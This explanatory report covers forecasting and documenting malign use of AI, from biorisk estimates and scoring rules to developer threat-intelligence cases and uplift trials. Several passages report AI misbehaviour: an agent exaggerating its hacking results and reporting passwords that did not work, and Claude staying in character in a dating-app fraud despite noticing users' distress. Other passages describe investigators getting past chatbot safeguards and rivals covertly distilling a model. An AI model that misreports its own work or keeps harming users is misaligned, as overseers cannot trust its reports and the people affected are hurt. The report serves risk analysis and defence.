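# Malign Use of Advanced AI and the Limits of Predicting AI-Driven Social Change

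## What is the worry, and what would a forecast of it have to get right?

Malign use of advanced AI is the deliberate use of powerful AI systems to harm, deceive, rob or dominate other people. It became a distinct research subject around 2018, when researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. AI developers and governments now plan against it, which requires forecasts. These are difficult to make because they involve both a new technology and people who don't want their choices predicted.

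In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. In another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts put the risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also hardened their models against users who try to trick them and the law required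 sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

Those numbers depend on much more than AI. To get from a virology test to an epidemic, a forecaster has to guess how many people want to start one, how many of them would fail without help, and how far a chatbot's advice carries over to a real laboratory. Participants also misjudged AI progress. Most expected AI to match the virologists some time after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' own answers then imply a risk nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. The earlier forecast had used passing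 a test about laboratory work as a proxy for getting a novice through it, which is a different achievement.

### Misuse, accidents and capture

In misuse, an AI system works as intended for a user who wants to cause harm. In an accident, the system does something nobody wanted, such as recommending the wrong dose of a drug. A third possibility is that the system pursues its own aims against the people who run it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large international panel, groups these risks somewhat differently. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the report's categories are malicious use, malfunctions (which include both unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market.

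Forecasters have practical reasons to separate misuse from accidents. Engineers can estimate an accident rate by running a system many times and counting its failures, but this doesn't work for attacks, because attackers choose when to act and change their methods when defenders catch on. Some cases involve both. If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into one company and it also breaks into three others, the requested intrusion is misuse and the rest are accidents, though a statistician will probably count them all as one incident.

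Capture is a separate worry, in which a few people gain lasting control of powerful AI, through theft, office, ownership or hidden influence, and use it to hold power over everyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made much the same distinction between "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" in an essay that Gizmodo reported on.

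Misuse and capture call for different forecasts. Misuse can be forecast as a rate, based on the number of attackers, how often they try, and how often they succeed. Capture is closer to a single event that might happen once and then be very hard to undo. Measures against one can also worsen the other. Limiting the strongest models to a few trusted groups keeps them from terrorists, but it also makes control of those groups more valuable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, points to a conflict of this kind between measures against rogue actors and measures against the gradual growth of surveillance. For capture, technical progress may not be the main thing to watch. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that widespread surveillance was already possible for anyone with enough money, and that whether it happens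 depends more on politics than on technology.

### Who the malign actors are

| Actor | Typical means | Typical motives |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Their own skill, ordinary equipment, little money | Grievance, ideology, notoriety |
| Criminal groups | Shared tools, stolen accounts, proceeds of earlier crimes | Profit |
| Companies | Staff, capital, lawful access to AI | Profit, dominance of a market |
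| States | Intelligence services, large budgets, patience, legal force | Espionage, military advantage, control of their own people |
| Insiders at AI developers | Access to the models and to the safeguards around them | Money, ideology, ambition, pressure from outsiders |

Most of these appear in real cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors behind them include suspected state groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Insiders are absent, as expected, because the report covers people who use the company's models.

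A forecast of misuse depends heavily on motive. An extortionist needs victims who are alive and able to pay, so an epidemic would not serve their purpose. The 0.3% in the epidemic study therefore concerns the very few people who want mass death and would act on it, while a forecast of AI-assisted fraud concerns an enormous population. Small populations are harder to count, and one unusual person can make the estimate wrong.

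A forecast must treat the means of malicious actors with the same care. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides them into technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang also reviews an earlier scheme from the research organisation RAND, which sorts attackers who might steal a model's parameters into five tiers. From lowest to highest, these are amateurs, lone professionals with a few weeks and up to 10,000 dollars, crime syndicates and insiders, routine operations by leading cyber powers, and those powers' top-priority operations.

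AI developers are often much vaguer than this. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve of them. Magic, a small AI company, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. A claim that a model is "safe against terrorists" means little unless someone specifies which terrorists, and how much time and money they have.

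Some evidence also suggests that the gap in capability between amateur and state attackers is shrinking. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker with stolen access, various criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed teams of skilled operators. Its investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable clue to who is behind it. The company published its most notable cases, so they show that such campaigns are possible but not how common they are.

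### From capability to social change

Suppose a forecaster knows the actors. A forecast about society still has to pass through three stages, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, set out for RAND:

1. **Capability.** An AI system that can do the thing exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it.
2. **Deployment.** People build the capability into products and routines that many others use.
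3. **Social transformation.** The effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

The gaps between stages can be long. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. But at least part of a gap can be short, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

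Uncertainty compounds from one stage to the next. A forecaster who is 80% sure of each of three stages, assuming the earlier ones happen, should be only 51% sure of the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

Malign use changes the middle stage because a single successful group can cause an epidemic, whereas higher productivity requires millions of firms to change how they work. Sarma and colleagues therefore want security measures to follow capability, without waiting for wide deployment. The last stage changes too, because much of the social effect of an attack comes from the reaction to it. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could bring sudden, heavy-handed regulation, including compulsory data collection and limits on the distribution of models. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, predicted an AI-driven attack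 serious enough for NATO or the United Nations to meet urgently. Both are forecasts about institutions, and both depend on what an attacker decides to do.

Many forecasts try to predict transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that such definitions leave the comparison vague, and propose that the core of the idea is change that is practically irreversible. Their example is nuclear weapons, which have narrow uses but permanently changed war and diplomacy. By that standard, a single malign use of AI could transform one part of life even if the economy stayed much the same.

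### Risk, deep uncertainty and unknown unknowns

Some uncertainty can be expressed as a probability. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to detect it, but they still have to find out how often the drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate measurable risk, where people can describe the event and enough cases exist to estimate its probability. The estimate may still be poor. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) lists missing data, measurement error and unreliable sources as problems that compound one another. More and better data would help with all of them.

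Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the right model, on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. AI catastrophe is an example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an expert estimate of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 alongside Amodei's 25% for human extinction within the next few decades. Extinction is the narrower and more extreme event, so the disagreement is wider than the gap between the two figures. There is no body of past cases that would settle it.

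Then there are unknown unknowns, events that nobody has thought of. Nobody can give a current example, for obvious reasons, but history has plenty. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and for some forty years damage to the ozone layer was on nobody's list of their dangers. Carpenter and colleagues stress that this is worse than lacking a probability, since probability theory needs a list of describable events before it can begin. (The philosopher Karl Popper went further and argued that some of what shapes the future is unpredictable in principle.)

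One proposal sorts catastrophes into the unimagined, the imagined but not yet seen, and the observed. Teams of scenario writers would keep moving items out of the first group so that insurance underwriters could put rough odds and costs on them. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, where a federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Writing more scenarios lengthens the list of imagined catastrophes but doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

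### How to score a forecast

People come to trust a forecast by checking it, which is possible only if the forecast could turn out to be wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

For probabilities the basic test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the days on which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, about 70% turn out wet. Calibration alone is a low bar, because someone who gives the yearly average every day will pass it while telling nobody when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does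 not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to beat that to be worth consulting on questions that could go either way.

If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the same scoring rule gives 0.000009 to the forecaster who said 0.3% and 0.000225 to the one who said 1.5%. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the difference is far too small to show who was right. An epidemic would occur on average once every 67 years at 1.5% a year, and about once every 333 years at 0.3%. Scores can identify good forecasters of frequent events, but Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that their skill carries over to rare and unprecedented ones.

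Producing more forecasts doesn't help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has AI models estimate catastrophic risks every week, and the best of those models approach superforecaster accuracy on a standard test. The models can also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster, but checking any of these forecasts still requires waiting for the same rare events.

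### From one year to a century

Small yearly risks add up. If f is the chance of an event in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

If f is 1% and T is 100 years, P is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. The epidemic study's annual rates of 0.3% and 1.5% give probabilities of 26% and 78% over a century. The difference between those rates therefore matters a great deal over that period, even though no single year could settle which is right.

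The formula counts events without accounting for their size. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates size as well for one scenario, in which AI makes many more science graduates able to synthesise dangerous viruses and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A forecaster who accepts the probabilities but doubts that an epidemic would kill that many people should reject the 12,000 figure.

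This arithmetic assumes that f stays constant and that the years are independent, and neither is likely with malign actors. Better AI may raise f, better safeguards may lower it, and a successful attack may inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown. Uncertainty about f also makes the years dependent. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one event in a century is now about 43%, half the 86.7% for a yearly risk of 2%, because each year without an event is slight evidence that the risk is zero.

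## What are malign actors doing with AI now?

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies whose models people misuse. When a developer catches someone preparing an attack with its model, it bans the account, and every few months it publishes the cases it considers most important. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons, biology and illicit distillation. In illicit distillation, a rival company tries to copy the abilities of Anthropic's model, Claude, by secretly training its own model on Claude's answers.

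Nearly all the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Only one, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The cases therefore mostly show what people did with somewhat less capable models.

### Cyber operations

In October 2025 the gains to attackers looked modest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024, and that the hackers in its latest cases had gained no new offensive capability from its models. They were adding AI to work they already did. A Russian-speaking malware developer asked ChatGPT for pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Chinese-language operators used it to polish phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

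Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had already described criminals who used AI coding agents to scale up data extortion. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, using tools such as a command line.) The two companies have different customers and products, so part of the apparent jump after October 2025 may come from comparing reports by different companies.

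In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to hack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators still had to check its output.

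By September 2026, Anthropic had seen coordinated AI agents used by every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some groups built their own systems for coordinating agents, while others downloaded public ones. In a typical setup, a lead agent divides the job among other agents, which work in parallel. Stored notes let the agents resume the next day where they stopped.

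One of these operations was a Russian espionage campaign that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian foreign intelligence. The spies copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the full development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

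AI helped at every stage, from researching targets and sending phishing emails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Once a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to spend time and money on a replacement. In this operation, AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's tools and rebuilt the tools until they went undetected. People chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can develop them.

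Criminals used agents mainly for speed. The company suspects that several of the groups it disrupted were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its business customers. It also copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attackers used one stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

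These criminals often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. They gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving a company's data, and left it to work out how. They still picked the victims, reviewed the stolen data and decided how to make money from it.

Some large campaigns needed only a small staff. One French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist also published a search engine on the dark web that let users look up by name people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Two of the operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates.

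Anthropic says none of these operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and software that its owners hadn't updated, as attackers did before AI. The main change was a fall in the cost of labour, which makes it worthwhile to attack victims who previously weren't worth the trouble. OpenAI's 2025 finding was about new capabilities, so the number of attacks could still have risen a lot.

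New software flaws are a partial exception. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it knew of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI's help. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own errors probably hindered them and that the vendor has since fixed the flaw. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report went further, using one automated workflow to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

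Attackers can also do a lot of damage with publicly known flaws. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google's November 2026 findings include a framework that wrote and launched attacks without human input, using flaws for which fixes already existed. Such attacks have to come before the victim's IT department installs the fix, so an agent that works all night has an advantage. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly adopting systems of several agents.

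Greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes, a person directed every step.

Attackers have also begun to steal access to AI itself. They can resell a stolen key to a company's AI account, or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal who had robbed hotel-booking platforms attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but every attempt failed.

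### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic describes nine, run by governments, state media, political activists and private firms that sell the service. Claude wrote articles and social media posts for them and also did office work. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used it to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to recommend which radio staff to dismiss. Claude refused when the same operator asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

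Researchers and OpenAI both measure the reach of these campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale. Content at level 1 stays within one community on one platform, while content at higher levels has spread across platforms, into mainstream media or into public life. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that most campaigns OpenAI tracks score 1 or 2, and that the two it exposed in October 2026 were the first it rated as high-impact. The table compares these two campaigns with Anthropic's cases and earlier OpenAI ratings from CyberScoop and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

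| Operation | Main output | Reach (1–6) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets made to look like ordinary citizens' opinions | 1 | Anthropic |
| Chinese-origin campaigns in the US, including one against data centres | Posts from fake accounts | 1 and 2 | CyberScoop |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 | Anthropic |
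| Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 | Anthropic |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 | Anthropic |
| Russian sham institute | A website with copied academic work and a pro-Russian index | Low 3 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | 4 | Anthropic |
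| Iranian fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 | Johnson |
| Russian front research centre in Latin America | Research reports, fake leaks and fake audio | 5 | Johnson |

Volume doesn't predict reach in these cases. The French agency published about ninety times as many articles as the Iranian operation but scored two levels lower, partly because Anthropic stopped it before it had built an audience. But the campaigns that spread furthest got into channels people already followed, such as a radio station or established news sites.

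People still did much of the work in the two October campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of its research centre. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited people in Latin America who apparently had no idea that they worked for Russians. These recruits produced much of its published research. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings and updates for their bosses. In one fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz, which the government denied.

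The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitch them to editors. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI said the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

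A model's refusal may not stop a campaign that has other resources. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

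Reach is also only a stand-in for effect. A government may deny a rumour because it is alarming, even if few people believe it, and the denial still raises the campaign's score. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether these campaigns change public opinion.

### Surveillance

In surveillance, AI mostly replaced staff. Anthropic found one consultant in Mali using Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system covers all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records and text messages and can produce a dossier on any phone number, without requiring a warrant, as the consultant requested. In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts shrank to a single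 office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

AI also made up for missing language skills. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they came in and role-played an expert who checked the deception for mistakes. It declined some of the most serious requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

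Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that governments also used Claude to choose whom to watch. One Iranian unit had it analyse 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Such surveillance can help a government keep power, which matters more than how many analysts it saves.

Anthropic's safeguards, its measures for refusing, detecting or blocking harmful use, worked unevenly here. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped write much of the surveillance software. Requests for such software are hard to judge in isolation because code that collects and sorts records has many legitimate uses.

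### Fraud

The only new fraud case in Anthropic's report involves a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to keep paying to continue and believed they were meeting real users. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most 94 per person.

The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, and mixed their profiles in with the fake ones. These workers made the live video calls and followed users back on social media, which reassured users who had become suspicious. Another company's model suggested replies for the workers to send.

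Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with a companion chatbot, so no single one revealed the scheme. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Earlier reports describe other kinds of fraud. Anthropic's August 2025 report described North Koreans who used AI to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences. In October 2025, OpenAI described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to work faster and make fewer errors. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. That's encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, not amounts of money, and one successful scam can cost a victim more than many correct warnings save.

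### Weapons and biology

Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop software for weapons or for choosing targets. They already had expertise and access to hardware, and Claude did work that would otherwise have needed software engineers.

The Yemeni group was working on guided rockets and longer-range missiles. It divided the work among several copies of Claude, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team built software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded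 some of the code onto real circuit boards.

The five biological cases are harder to classify because the people involved, all working scientists, may not be malign actors. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. In each case, the research could serve either medicine or weapons, and the scientists hid where they were or what they were doing.

In one case, a user sought help with a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application named civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request. In another case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards limited the researcher to older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help these gave to be mainly clerical.

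None of the five resembles the lone attacker in the epidemic forecasts. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not take the cases as a sign that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent. But a lone attacker could easily be absent from a few months of one company's records even if the danger were real.

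### What the companies can and can't see

An AI developer sees what people ask its model and what the model answers, but it often has to guess what happened next. OpenAI said in 2025 that it couldn't verify what the Russian-speaking malware developer did outside ChatGPT, and Anthropic relies on public evidence and other companies to follow an influence campaign once it goes live. Many operations use several models. The dating studio used at least three, each for a different job, so no AI developer could have seen the whole scheme from its own records.

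The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic prefers notable cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse", and this affects how much attention each kind of harm gets. A familiar scam would have little chance of appearing even if it were repeated ten thousand times, so having one new case of fraud and nine of influence operations doesn't mean that influence operations are nine times as common.

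*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares malicious use of Claude with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) gives the main figures: 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, of which 67.3% used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. These figures are more representative than a few showcase cases, but they leave out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, and a rise in bans could come from better detection or more users.

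Companies' commercial interests are another reason to treat their reports with care. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents findings on autonomous attacks alongside a Google security product. When OpenAI exposed the Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres, CyberScoop pointed out that the company was not a neutral party because it was raising money to build data centres. CyberScoop also noted that OpenAI did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to them. In its distillation cases, Anthropic is accusing its own competitors.

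Such interests don't make the cases false, and outsiders have confirmed parts of several of them. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of a method that the Russian spies used to reach hotel guests. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries. Anthropic also reports failures of its own safeguards, which a company would probably leave out of pure advertising.

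The largest gap in the record concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them. A developer can't inspect the requests of someone who runs such a model on their own computers, or cut off their access. The record contains only a few signs of such use. The Malian surveillance system runs on models inside the country, so banning the consultant stopped Claude's help with the design but left the system working. A Chinese researcher built software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan as its default scenario, and connected it to a model on an internal network.

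Anthropic also found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their own models. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought it was using Moonshot's Kimi model when it had Claude analyse footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to judge whether one person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic saw these requests only because Moonshot had passed them on.

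Better safeguards may push more misuse out of view. After Anthropic blocked requests from the virus researchers' platform, the platform's developer arranged for other companies' models to answer them. If Anthropic finds fewer such cases next year, no one will be able to tell from the number alone whether people gave up or switched to other companies' models.

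## How much does AI add to what a malign actor could do anyway?

Most attackers in AI developers' reports could have done some harm without AI. A forecast of misuse therefore needs an estimate of uplift, which is how much more a malign actor can do with AI than with the best other tools available. If a chatbot gives a thief instructions they could have found in a library in ten minutes, the uplift is about ten minutes of saved time.

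Uplift from AI depends on who is using it. A state intelligence service already employs good hackers, so AI mainly saves it time and wages, while someone who can't program may gain a new ability. A single figure for "AI uplift" means little without a stated actor and task.

### Ways to measure uplift

The most direct way to measure what AI adds is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign similar people to two groups, give one group AI and the other only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how well they do at a task. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. Trials are slow and expensive. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Other methods are cheaper or closer to real attacks, but they leave out part of the comparison.

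| Method | What researchers compare | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | People with AI and similar people without it | Rare successes, expert users, newer models |
| Expert test | A model's answers and experts' answers | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| Simulated network | How far different models get in an attack | Defenders who fight back, and what a human attacker would have managed |
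| Field case | What an attacker did with AI and what they probably could have done without it | Attackers nobody caught |

A related kind of test checks only whether chatbots will provide dangerous help. For GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators for the US Congress got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained feasible information for planning attacks.

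### Biology

Tests comparing AI with experts gave the first strong reason to worry about AI's use in biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to help with laboratory problems, the leading model in 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested more than 30 models and concluded that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

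The largest public trial of whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory had a much less dramatic result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

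Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With a success rate of only 6.6% without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

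Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. At keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

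In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They clearly underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners. But they expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is consistent with the trial's results.

The participants' experience suggests why the models didn't help more. When participants had to choose and assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

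A second study from the same period found a large effect on work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

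The beginners using AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for beginners without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, so the result doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot is as good as a virologist. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, which suggests that people who learn to use the models well could gain more.

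AI made no clear difference on one set of problems about designing viruses. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the paper that contained the key method, so nobody needed help to find it. Uplift depends on what people have without AI, so AI adds less when they already have the right document.

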